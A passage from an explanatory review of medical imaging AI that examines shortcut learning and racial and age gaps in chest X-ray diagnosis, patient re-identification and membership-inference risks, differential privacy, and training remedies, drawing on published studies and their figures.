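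In MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients with Medicaid. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In the NIH collection, the rate was instead highest for men and for patients over 80, although the collection included few patients that old.

Groups with more underdiagnosis usually had fewer healthy patients wrongly labelled as ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random errors would not produce this pattern, so the networks must be selectively underdiagnosing these groups. But a difference in severity is enough to produce the same pattern in groups A and B above.

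Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) that the experiment could not separate bias in the networks from bias in the data. The groups differed in age and health. Among women in CheXpert, "no finding" applied to 7% of White patients and 9% of Black patients over 40, but to 15% of White patients and 21% of Black patients under 40. They argued that a single threshold will give unequal error rates when groups differ this much.

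They also objected to the labels. If radiologists had overlooked disease in some Black patients, those patients' X-rays would be labelled "no finding", and the test would penalize a network for detecting the disease and reward it for repeating the radiologists' mistake. A fair network could therefore look biased, or a biased one fair. A program had also extracted the labels from written reports, and its "no finding" labels scored as low as 0.76 against radiologists' labels, where 1 is perfect agreement. Seyyed-Kalantari's team had acknowledged that the labels might already contain doctors' biases, and feared that networks would amplify them.

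Glocker's team measured how much of the gap the mix of patients could explain. They set a threshold so that 20% of all sick patients were labelled "no finding", then resampled the test sets so that each racial group had the same number of patients, with similar ages and disease rates.

| Sick patients labelled "no finding" | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
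| CheXpert, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |

The gap between Black and White patients shrank from 3 points to none in CheXpert and from 6 points to 1 in MIMIC-CXR. Networks trained on one collection and tested on the other gave the same original rates for Black patients, 23% and 25%. This also suggests that the gap came from the patients in the test set rather than something peculiar to the training data.

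Age is a more likely reason for the change than the share of healthy patients, because these rates count only sick patients and equalising that share would not by itself change them. Black patients were on average about eight years younger than White patients in CheXpert and five years younger in MIMIC-CXR, and Glocker and colleagues found that the network's features for younger patients tended to resemble those for "no finding". The network may therefore have been using youth as a sign of health. If so, matching for age removed the racial gap but not the reliance on age, which could still lead the network to miss disease in young patients.

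Resampling did not close the gap in sensitivity for fluid around the lungs. Among patients who had it, the networks detected it in 72% of Black patients and 78% of White patients in CheXpert, and in 80% and 85% in MIMIC-CXR. The AUC was lower for Black patients in CheXpert (0.85 against 0.87) but higher in MIMIC-CXR (0.90 against 0.89). The lower sensitivity in MIMIC-CXR therefore seems to come from the threshold rather than a poorer ability to recognise the fluid. Glocker's team found no strong evidence that the networks used race, but could not rule out a weak effect.

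Lotfinia and colleagues have since tested 117 chest X-ray models on the same two collections. None had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups within either hospital. But false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with medians of 12 and 6 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease. Models built on an untrained network showed the same pattern. These results support the view that racial gaps arise mostly at the shared threshold, but they don't show whether race itself, the mix of patients or the type of X-ray shifts the scores.

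The two teams were partly answering different questions. Glocker's team asked what caused the gap, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari's team argued that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when disease is more common in some groups than in others. On the original MIMIC-CXR figures, a network would wrongly clear 25 of every 100 sick Black patients and 19 of every 100 sick White patients, and the six additional Black patients would go without prompt treatment whatever caused the gap.

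### Breaking the link between attribute and disease

Researchers can control the mix of patients by building the training data themselves. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital, some of whom had heart failure. They chose training patients so that an attribute matched the diagnosis exactly. In the training set for age, for example, everyone with heart failure was 63 or older and everyone else was younger. In the test set, the attribute and the diagnosis were unrelated.

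They repeated the experiment with pneumonia in the two public collections. These are the AUCs for the diagnosis when the attribute was sex:

| Data | No link in training | Sex matched the diagnosis in training |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, heart failure | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pneumonia | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| CheXpert, pneumonia | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The training sets were of similar size, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the fall. The effect was not significant for age or pacemakers in the Michigan data, where the test set had only 111 patients.

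The team also checked whether the network's score for heart failure could predict sex. Because sex and heart failure were unrelated in the test set, a score based only on signs of heart failure should predict sex with an AUC of about 0.5. In an ordinary network trained on the skewed data, the score predicted sex with an AUC of 0.92 and heart failure with an AUC of only 0.59, so the network had mostly learned to recognise sex. A hospital can run this check on any model if it has enough patients to build such a test set, though differences in severity could still affect the result.

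Their remedy was to learn the features from a related task in which the link is absent:

1. Train the network on the public X-rays, then on pneumonia in the Michigan patients.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Train the last layer on the skewed heart failure data.

| Attribute that matched heart failure | Ordinary training | Public X-rays first, all layers retrained | Full remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
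| Age | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Sex | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The remedy raised the AUC for heart failure in every case. For sex, race and pacemakers, most of the improvement came from training on the public X-rays first. Some reliance remained, since the score still predicted sex with an AUC of 0.84. The remedy requires a second disease that shares visible signs with the first but has no strong link to the attribute.

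In a further experiment, Jabbour and colleagues changed only how strongly they blurred each image. When the blur matched the diagnosis in training and was easy to detect, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Differences between patients can't explain this fall, because the experiment used the same patients throughout. The remedy raised the AUC to 0.69.

These experiments show that networks readily use an attribute when it predicts the diagnosis perfectly. The link between attribute and diagnosis is much weaker in real data, so a hospital still needs to test its own model.

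### Varying how strongly a network encodes age

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, developed a method for attributes such as age, which may be a legitimate clue to disease. If a network's unequal performance comes from using age as a shortcut, making it encode age more strongly should make the inequality worse. The method, called ShorT, works as follows:

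1. Give the diagnostic network a second output that predicts age from the same features.
2. Train many versions, changing how much the age output influences those features.
3. Freeze each version and train a probe to predict age. A smaller error means stronger encoding.
4. Measure how much each version's sensitivity and false alarm rate change with the patient's age.
5. Discard versions that diagnose poorly, and check whether unfairness rises with encoding in the rest.

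In step 2, each training update changes the shared parameters θ like this:

θ ← θ − η(∇L_disease + λ∇L_age)

Each gradient (∇L) gives the direction in which its task's error grows fastest, and η is the step size. λ pushes the network to encode age if it is positive and to discard age if it is negative. Brown and colleagues trained five networks at each of 25 values of λ, for 125 in total.

For step 4, they fitted two curves for the chance of a flag against age, one in patients with the disease and one in patients without it. Unfairness, *s*, is the average steepness of the two curves, regardless of whether they rise or fall. The odds of a flag change by a factor of about e^(10*s*) per decade of age, so *s* = 0.01 means a change of about 10.5%.

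They tested the method on NIH X-rays by making the link between age and fluid around the lungs stronger or weaker.

| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without fluid | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | About zero | 0.12 (not significant) |

A larger age error means weaker encoding, so a negative correlation indicates a shortcut. The method found a strong shortcut where the team had created one, none where they had removed the age gap, and a weak one in the original data, although the age gap there was small.

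The experiment also gives some of the clearest evidence that encoding an attribute is different from relying on it. Among networks whose probes predicted age with similar error (8.5 to 9.5 years), the average performance difference per decade of age was 1.6% for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data.

Networks that detected enlarged hearts in CheXpert were also less fair when they encoded race more strongly. Some versions were fairer than the original network and just as accurate.

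For acne, by contrast, the correlation was only −0.18 and not significant (p = 0.07), even though patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those with other skin conditions, and the network encoded age strongly and performed very unequally by age. Brown's team concludes that a shortcut was not the main cause of the unequal performance, and suggests that acne may look different in some patients or that the labels may be less reliable. But a weak shortcut remains possible, because −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data.

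ShorT tests a way of training a network on a particular dataset, not one finished model, and it doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. It can also mislead if varying λ barely changes how strongly the network encodes the attribute, or if some groups are too small for their error rates to be reliable. Discarding age may remove signs of disease that become more common with age, so a hospital also has to check whether accuracy falls.

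### Locating the shortcut in the image

ShorT doesn't show which parts of an image a network uses. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* presents OSCAR, a method that tries to identify those parts by comparing three networks: the diagnostic network under test, one trained to make the same diagnosis on data balanced by the attribute, and one trained to predict the attribute.

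1. For each test image, make a heat map of the areas that mattered most to each network.
2. Divide the maps into blocks and rank the blocks by importance.
3. Take each block's median rank across all the images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Remove from the rankings of the tested network and the attribute network whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict.
5. Calculate the correlation between what remains of the two rankings.

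A high partial correlation means that the tested network relies more on the areas that reveal the attribute than the balanced network does.

The researchers trained networks to detect fluid in 10,000 CheXpert X-rays. All but 50 of the images showed either women with fluid or men without it. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the type of network and how they divided the image. It fell towards zero when they added more images of women without fluid and men with it. For Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans, the partial correlation was 0.89.

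A probe was less useful for detecting the change. In one type of network, its AUC for sex was 0.92 with the most skewed data and 0.91 with balanced data. In another, it fell from 0.88 to 0.76, still well above chance.

The blocks that contributed most to the correlation were spread across much of the chest X-ray, which fits the earlier finding that covering one region doesn't hide race. The researchers then tried reducing the influence of these blocks when the network made a prediction. In photographs of faces, where networks had used gender to predict hair colour, accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75% in one network. In chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% in one network and fell from 35% to 33% in another.

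OSCAR's evidence is correlational, because two networks can use the same area of an image for different reasons. Breast tissue, for example, can overlap the lower lungs, where fluid often collects. Comparison with the balanced network should reduce this problem, but that network may use shortcuts too. The method also requires the anatomy to line up across images and the heat maps to accurately reflect what the network uses. Because it combines all the test images, it can miss a shortcut that affects only a few patients.

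### Changing the feature and watching the output

The most direct test is to remove the suspected shortcut from the input and check whether the model's score changes, as Lin's team did when they erased the calipers from ultrasound images. The patient and the disease stay the same, so differences between groups can't explain a change in the score.

Features such as the view of the chest are harder to change, because changing them alters the whole image. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses an image generator to produce the same patient's X-ray as it might look from the other view. The researchers trained networks to detect fluid, varying how closely the view matched the diagnosis across ten levels of bias. They then compared each network's output on the original image, the edited image and a control image changed at random without the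 generator. This exposed shortcuts that ordinary measures of accuracy had missed.

The control matters because any alteration can move the score a little:

effect of the view = average change after the edit − average change after the control

If the edit changes the score by 0.15 on average and the control changes it by 0.02, about 0.13 is attributable to the view. This is not conclusive, because the generator could leave traces in the edited image that the control image lacks.

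The researchers also used the generator's images to train networks to rely less on the view. They tested those networks with a different generator, because a network could otherwise have passed by learning the quirks of the first generator's edits.

Researchers can also add a disease instead of changing an attribute. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a free tool that adds a chosen abnormality to a real X-ray. If adding fluid also raises a model's score for an unrelated disease, the model may be using one disease as a shortcut for another. The results suggested that leading models that detect several diseases may use such shortcuts.

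Race is much harder to test by editing. Nobody knows exactly which features reveal it, and a generator that learned from hospital data may alter signs of disease too. For example, if older patients in its training data often had enlarged hearts, the generator might also enlarge the heart in Ms Carter's image when asked to make her look older, and a correct model should then change its diagnosis. A radiologist who doesn't know which images are edited can check whether the disease still looks the same. Until researchers can change race alone, a hospital can edit individual cues that differ between racial groups, such as the view or the contrast, and test whether the model relies on them.

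## Testing whether a scan or a trained model exposes a patient

An attacker needs something already linked to Ms Carter's name to trace her through a de-identified X-ray or a model trained on it. The three attacks below differ in what that something is. Unlike the attack on redacted notes, none of them depends on predicting her borough or insurance.

| What the attacker already has | What the attacker does | What the attacker could learn |
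|---|---|---|
| Another scan with her name on it | Searches a public dataset for the same body | Her other scans and diagnoses |
| A photograph of her | Compares it with a face produced from a scan | Which scan is hers |
| Her medical record and access to the model | Checks whether the model is unusually confident about the record | Whether her data was in the training set |

### Matching two X-rays

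Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a network to judge whether two chest X-rays show the same person. They used the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, in which numbers replace the names and black boxes cover any personal details in the image. The program compares two X-rays as follows:

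1. Two identical copies of a network each turn one X-ray into a list of 128 numbers.
2. The program takes the difference between the two lists, number by number.
3. A final layer combines the differences into a score from 0 to 1.
4. A score above 0.5 counts as a match.

The team trained the network on 800,000 pairs of scans, half of them from the same patient, and tested it on 100,000 pairs from patients not used in training. It classified 95.55% of the test pairs correctly, with an AUC of 0.9940. Another version recognised 97% of same-patient pairs when the scans were taken less than a year apart and 86% when they were taken twelve years apart. New diseases made almost no difference to the results.

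Heat maps suggested that the network relied mainly on the ribs and the outline of the lungs. Packhäuser and colleagues suspect that traces of the hospital's own processing may also have helped. Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026), in *LAPIS*, tested a similar possibility on NIH X-rays that a network had compressed and rebuilt. Their best matcher had an AUC of 0.961, which fell to 0.921 when they compared each patient only with others whose X-rays had similar technical properties. The equipment therefore explains some, but not most, of the matcher's performance.

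### Searching a whole collection

Half the pairs in Packhäuser's test were true matches, but in a search almost none are. The network wrongly matched 889 of the 50,000 pairs from different patients (1.78%) and missed 7.13% of the pairs from the same patient. Suppose an attacker compares Ms Carter's named X-ray with one X-ray from each of 30,805 patients, one of whom is Ms Carter:

wrong matches = 30,804 × 0.0178 ≈ 548

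The search has a 93% chance of including the right patient, but only about one match in 590 would be correct. (The overall error rate of 4.45% would give about 1,370 wrong matches, but it also counts missed matches, so it is the wrong rate to use.)

An attacker can do much better by ranking the X-rays by similarity and choosing the top one. Packhäuser and colleagues trained a second network to do this and also tested it, without retraining, on two other collections.

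| Collection | X-rays | Closest match is the same patient |
|---|---|---|
| NIH test set | 25,596 | 99.6% |
| CheXpert | 6,454 | 94.4% |
| COVID-19 collection | 781 | 88.2% |

Shrinking the NIH images from 1,024 to 224 pixels across lowered the first figure only to 97.6%, so sharing smaller images offers little protection.

However, a ranking always puts some image first, even if the patient isn't in the collection. The network was right 99.6% of the time, so at least that share of the NIH test images must have had another X-ray of the same patient in the collection. The test therefore doesn't show how often a search would pick out a stranger when the patient is absent. An attacker who didn't know whether Ms Carter was in the collection would need a similarity cut-off, which would bring back the problem of false matches.

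Near-identical images can also make matching look easier than it is. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026) mentions this criticism of an earlier study of eye photographs. Its own test on the UK Biobank, a large British health study, avoided this problem by using one photograph of each eye from each of two visits. The system ranked the correct eye first 97.2% of the time among 4,440 eyes.

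Vargas Quiros and colleagues built the system to catch filing errors. Experts checked the images it flagged and found mislabelled photographs in all three collections. When record numbers are missing, a hospital could similarly use X-ray matching to find patients who appear in both the training and test sets.

To trace someone in a public dataset, the attacker still needs a named X-ray, perhaps from a stolen CD or a data breach. The dataset could then reveal the patient's later diagnoses. In the NIH data, about 43% of patients had repeat X-rays, and 50.0% of their images showed a listed abnormality, compared with 26.7% of images from patients X-rayed once. The patients who can be exposed by linking X-rays within the collection are therefore sicker than average.

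Paul and colleagues tried to prevent matching by replacing part of the network's internal description of each X-ray with a mixture from two other patients. The AUC for matching different X-rays of the same patient fell from 0.974 on the original images to 0.791. The average AUC for diagnosis fell from 0.812 to 0.786 when the model was trained on the altered images.

They also tested PriCheXy-Net, an earlier method that slightly warps the image. Its developers had reported a matching AUC of 0.577, but it was 0.826 in the new test, which used a different matching task and let the attackers train on altered images. A hospital that tests such a method should also let the attacker train on altered images, since a matcher that hasn't been trained on them may fail only because they look unfamiliar.

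### Whether radiologists remember patients

Ethics committees sometimes worry that a radiologist will recognise a patient in a research dataset. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) tested this with radiologists in a German hospital network. Each reported on ten chest X-rays labelled with invented names, without knowing that a memory test would follow. At least 24 hours later, they saw new X-rays of six of those patients and X-rays of six other people.

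The main analysis covered 396 judgements by the 33 radiologists with complete data. They said they remembered 50.0% of the patients they had seen before and 20.2% of those they had not. They correctly recalled the patient's invented name or position in the first session in only five cases (1.3%). Three of those five were positions, and guessing among ten positions would have produced about two correct answers from the 18 attempts for returning patients.

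At these rates, a radiologist viewing a dataset of 1,000 X-rays that included one patient they knew would have a 50% chance of recognising that patient and would make about 202 false recognitions, so only 0.25% of the recognitions would be correct.

Fink and colleagues describe their estimate as an upper bound because the interval was short and half the patients were familiar. That holds for patients a radiologist has seen once in a reading session, but a radiologist might be more likely to remember a long-term patient or an unusual implant. The network compared two X-rays directly while the radiologists had to rely on memory, so the results don't show that a network can detect more in an X-ray than a doctor can.

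### From a scan to a face

A head scan can identify a patient by her face. Fink and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Schwarz and colleagues used face-recognition software to identify anonymous MRI volunteers. Simkó (2026) makes the much broader claim in *MirrorNet* that a pelvic scan is "in effect, a photograph of the patient".

Simkó used 8,580 CT slices from 180 patients and trained a network to turn a slice into a photograph of a face. For patients left out of training, the average error was 0.163 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), or about 42 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

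Simkó had no photographs of the patients, however, and paired each scan with a photograph of an unrelated man from a public collection. A new patient's scan therefore contains no information about the face assigned to it, and the network can do little better than produce a typical face. Simkó writes that the network recovered gender, hair, build, age and skin tone well. But every photograph showed an adult man, so the network could get the gender right without using the scan, and any other resemblance in a new patient would be a coincidence.

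Simkó did not report the error from using the same average face for everyone, or test whether a person or program could pick the assigned photograph out of a line-up. The experiment therefore does not show that a scan can be used to recognize a patient or produce a likeness of one. A proper test would need photographs of the patients themselves, taken with their consent. With line-ups of 100 men of similar age, guessing would be right 1% of the time. A clearly higher score on new patients would be evidence that the scan reveals the face.

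### How membership inference works

A model is often slightly more confident about cases it was trained on. *Membership inference* uses this to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set:

1. The attacker enters Ms Carter's X-ray into the model and notes its confidence in the correct diagnosis.
2. The attacker uses other models to estimate how confident a model would be if it had trained on her X-ray, and if it had not.
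3. The attacker decides which of the two better fits the observed confidence.

An attacker who already has a patient's name and X-ray learns only whether she was in the training set. This reveals little if the model was trained on everyone who came to an emergency department. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) give a more worrying example in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*: a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Someone with a patient's blood results could learn that the patient has cancer by finding that they were in the training set.

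Removing names from the training data does not prevent a model from exposing patients. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not always enough*, attacked a model trained on 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries to assign diagnosis codes. The attack distinguished training notes from other notes with an AUC of 0.79. The share it flagged as training notes was 47 percentage points higher for actual training notes than for the others. Cutting the notes to 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words) reduced this difference to 39 points but also made the model worse at assigning codes.

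### Why the average hides the risk

Suppose an attack is always right about 10 patients and no better than guessing about the other 990. The average AUC is:

(10 × 1.0 + 990 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.505

A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the model was safe, even though an attacker could tell with near certainty that ten patients were in the training set.

Knolle and colleagues measured the risk for each patient separately. They used seven datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, eye scans, heart recordings (ECGs) and emergency department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so about 100 models had trained on any given patient and 100 had not. They then calculated how well the model's confidence separated the two groups:

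AUC for one record = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here μ_in and σ_in are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence scores from models trained on the record, and μ_out and σ_out are those from models trained without it. Each score is the log-odds ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct diagnosis. If Ms Carter's X-ray has an average score of 2 from models trained on it and 1 from the rest (probabilities of 88% and 73%), and both standard deviations are 0.5, the AUC is Φ(1.41), or about 0.92.

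In every dataset, the attack was close to guessing overall but highly successful against a few patients. Each patient's score was the highest from any of their records, so patients with many records could seem more vulnerable by chance. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* checked for this in a similar experiment on X-rays by assigning training-set membership at random. The cutoff for the most vulnerable 1% of patients was then an AUC of only about 0.61, so chance doesn't explain near-perfect scores.

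The risk also rose with more powerful models. For the skin photographs, Knolle and colleagues counted the images with an attack AUC of at least 0.95:

| Model | Images at near-certain risk |
|---|---|
| Small residual network | 0 |
| Larger residual network | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, 64-pixel images | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer, 128-pixel images | 1 in 10 |

The researchers attribute the increase to model capacity, but the last two rows use the same type and size of transformer, and the hundredfold increase between them came with larger images. They lacked patient numbers for this dataset, so they counted each image as a separate patient.

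An outside attacker would not have 200 models trained on the hospital's own data. In a more realistic test, Knolle's team attacked two public chest X-ray models, using a third for comparison, and got AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. However, in each test all the training images came from one hospital and all the non-training images from another, so differences between the hospitals may have contributed to these scores. The near-perfect results are better read as what a well-equipped attacker might achieve, and a hospital can use the same attack to test its own models.

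### Which patients are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues found that some groups were over-represented among the 1% of records most vulnerable to the attack. In the emergency department data, Medicaid patients' share of these records was 126% higher than their share of the full dataset. The increase was 31% for Black patients and 18% for patients with cancer. About 2.3% of Medicaid patients' records were therefore in the most vulnerable 1%, as were about 1.3% of Black patients' records.

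Rare findings had a much larger effect in the mammograms. Suspicious findings were nearly 13 times as common among the most vulnerable images as in the full dataset, although the models were trained only to predict breast density. Smaller groups tended to be more exposed, but the correlation was weak to moderate.

A model can encode a patient's race without making her easier to detect as a member of the training set. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* found almost no relationship in CheXpert between how strongly a network encoded a patient's age, sex or race and how vulnerable she was to an attack that tests for membership, after accounting for group size and unusual findings. Removing most of the demographic information that a simple probe could find left the attack's AUC about the same, at 0.913 compared with 0.907.

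How the researchers trained the final classifier mattered much more. With one set of image features, a small neural network trained for 30 passes through the data had an attack AUC of 0.907. Stopping after five passes reduced this to 0.694, with no loss in diagnostic performance. The features came from a network already trained on CheXpert, so the results may differ for features from other networks.

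### Returning patients

A model that memorises a patient can harm her even if nobody attacks the model. If Ms Carter's earlier X-rays showed healthy lungs and were in the training set, the model might recognise features of her body and give too low a score for collapsed lung when she returns with one.

In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained models on patients' older records and applied them to later ones. When patients returned with a new condition, models trained on their earlier records were less likely to detect it than models trained without those records. When patients' health had not changed, the models trained on their records did better. Most differences in predictions were small, but some exceeded 70 percentage points. In one collection of ECGs, the researchers found effects more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

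The increase in missed diagnoses was modest, and the researchers had deliberately included many patients with new conditions. De-identification makes the problem harder to manage, because a hospital that has removed the names can't easily tell which returning patients were in the training set.

### What differential privacy offers and costs

*Differential privacy* limits how much one record can affect the trained model. At each training step, the program caps the influence of every record and adds random noise. Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ by one record, and let *S* be any set of possible models. The guarantee is:

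P(training on *D* gives a model in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(training on *D′* gives a model in *S*) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Ignoring δ, if ε is 1, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of people outside the training set can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of those inside it. If ε is 5, the formula gives a limit of about 148%, and because this is above 100%, it guarantees no protection at that false alarm rate.

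This matters when a patient has several records, because the values of ε can add up. If Ms Carter has five X-rays and each is protected with ε = 1, the guarantee for her as a patient may be only ε = 5. Patient-level protection instead limits the combined effect of all her records. In the first of the two studies by Knolle and colleagues, stronger protection of individual records made attacks less successful, but at ε = 1 some patients still exceeded the limit that would apply to a single record.

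In the second study, Knolle and colleagues compared record-level and patient-level protection on ECGs. Record-level protection at ε = 1 still left many later predictions affected by a patient's earlier data. With patient-level protection, at most two later records in either ECG collection were affected at any setting, even at ε = 1,000, where the mathematical guarantee is practically meaningless. The improvement at that setting must therefore have come from something else, such as the noise and caps used in training, or the team's method of providing patient-level protection, which was to keep only each patient's most recent training record.

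The protection lowered diagnostic accuracy, partly because of the discarded records. The loss may be greatest for rare diseases, since a model may need to memorise unusual cases to diagnose similar ones later. Knolle and colleagues cite other work in which strong protection reduced accuracy only slightly. Simpler classifiers and shorter training can also reduce the risk with little loss of accuracy, but they don't guarantee protection for the patient with the most unusual record.

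## Training models that rely less on protected attributes

Suppose tests show that a model for fluid around the lungs uses sex or age as a shortcut and misses more disease in some groups than in others. The developer can intervene at four points:

| Where the remedy acts | What the developer does | Needs each patient's attribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Evens out the groups | Yes |
| Images | Crops or distorts them | No |
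| Training objective | Penalises features that reveal the attribute | Yes |
| Finished models | Picks one that encodes the attribute weakly | Yes, to train the probe |

### Rebalancing the data

A network gains from a shortcut only if the shortcut predicts the label, so the most direct remedy is to break that link in the training set. Suppose 1,000 X-rays are divided like this:

| | Fluid | No fluid |
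|---|---|---|
| Men | 475 | 25 |
| Women | 25 | 475 |

The rule "men have fluid and women don't" is right 95% of the time. If the program oversamples the two small groups, drawing each of their X-rays 19 times as often as each X-ray in the large groups, all four groups carry equal weight and the rule is right only half the time. Discarding X-rays from the large groups would also balance the groups, but it would leave only 100 X-rays.

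Oversampling keeps all the data, but the network trains on the same 50 X-rays repeatedly and may memorise them. Developers can also add artificial images to the small groups, as in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, although a generator trained on the same skewed data could reproduce the shortcut.

Rebalancing takes little effort and is worth trying first if the hospital has recorded the attribute and every group contains some patients. It removes only the correlations the developer has balanced for, so a model trained on data balanced by sex can still use chest drains as a shortcut. Rebalancing also changes how common the disease appears to be. If only 5% of women have fluid, a model trained on data in which half of them do will give women scores that are too high, and the developer will have to correct the scores afterwards.

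### Distorting the images

Sutariya and Petersen found that cropping X-rays to the lungs made race harder to predict on their external data. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) distorted the whole image instead. They randomly rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size and bent them with a fisheye effect. They hoped this would make the patterns that reveal a patient's group harder to learn.

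| MIMIC-CXR | Original images | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for race | 0.948 | 0.776 |
| AUC for sex (female or male) | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| AUC for ten findings | 0.744 | 0.724 |
| Difference in error rate by race | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| Difference in error rate by age | 0.208 | 0.179 |
| Difference in error rate by sex | 0.027 | 0.021 |

The abstract reports that the differences in error rate fell by about 5%, 14% and 22%, which are relative reductions. The largest absolute reduction was 2.9 percentage points, and the confidence intervals before and after overlapped heavily. The differences in AUC between age groups and between the sexes grew slightly.

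The results also give reason to doubt that hiding the attribute made the diagnoses fairer. Race became much harder to predict, but the racial difference in errors shrank the least in relative terms. The difference between the sexes shrank the most, although sex remained almost perfectly predictable.

For Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, the difference in error rate between age groups fell from 0.273 to 0.128, but the test set had only 243 images.

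Wang and colleagues also applied the distortions to a model they had already trained, by averaging its predictions over twelve distorted copies of each test image. This reduced the differences in error rate by about as much as retraining did. Distortion is therefore worth trying when nobody has recorded the patients' attributes or when the developer can't retrain the model.

### Training against a second network

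*Adversarial removal* attaches a second network, the adversary, to the diagnostic network's internal features. The adversary tries to predict the attribute, and the diagnostic network learns to make it fail:

minimise over θ and φ: L_disease(θ, φ) − λ L_attribute(θ, ψ*)

Here θ sets the internal features, φ turns them into a diagnosis, and ψ* is the adversary's best setting for predicting the attribute from those features. The two losses are the networks' errors. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the attribute. Training alternates between two steps:

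1. The adversary adjusts its own parameters to predict the attribute better.
2. The diagnostic network adjusts its parameters to diagnose better and to increase the adversary's error.

If this works, the adversary can do no better than guess. But it may also fail because it is too weak to find information that is still there. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* shows the same problem in a different method, which uses a formula to remove whatever a linear probe could use from a frozen network's features. With one set of chest X-ray features, the linear probe's AUC for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small neural network's AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.994.

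Even this incomplete removal affected the diagnoses. With one set of features, the rate at which ill patients were wrongly labelled healthy had been 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. After the removal, the gap was 5.4 points, and the diagnostic AUC had fallen by about 0.02. However, the rate for patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below that of the largest age group to 3.5 points above it. With another set of features, the gap for patients under 40 fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points, and the AUC fell by about 0.01.

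### When the attribute affects the risk of disease

Removing age can also remove real information about disease. Suppose 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have fluid around the lungs. If the features reveal nothing about age, the model flags the same share *q* of both groups. The share flagged can differ from the share who are ill only if the model makes mistakes, so the error rates *e* must satisfy:

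e_old ≥ |0.30 − q| and e_young ≥ |0.10 − q|

e_old + e_young ≥ 0.20

If the model flags 10% of each group, it misses at least two-thirds of the older patients with fluid. If it flags 30% of each group, at least a fifth of all younger patients get a false alarm. Better training can't avoid these errors, because they result from flagging the same share of two groups with different risks.

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) use this bound to argue against removing an attribute completely. They prefer to remove it within each diagnosis, so that the features of sick older patients match those of sick younger patients, and likewise for healthy patients. The model can then flag older patients more often, and if the matching is exact, its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. But if older patients tend to have more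 severe disease, the network has to remove that difference from the features too.

The researchers tested both kinds of removal on CheXpert X-rays after discarding half the women's positive cases. These are the results for sex and oedema (fluid in the lung tissue):

| | Ordinary training | Sex removed overall | Sex removed within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for oedema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
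| Best probe's AUC for sex | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Difference in error rates | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Difference in the share of flags that were correct | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Both methods made error rates more equal and lowered the AUC only slightly, but the reliability of a flag differed more between men and women. Overall removal did much more harm in Dutch census data, where the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71 and the difference in error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because those studies' methods had not removed the attribute completely. Their own X-ray results are consistent with this, since a probe could still predict sex better than chance.

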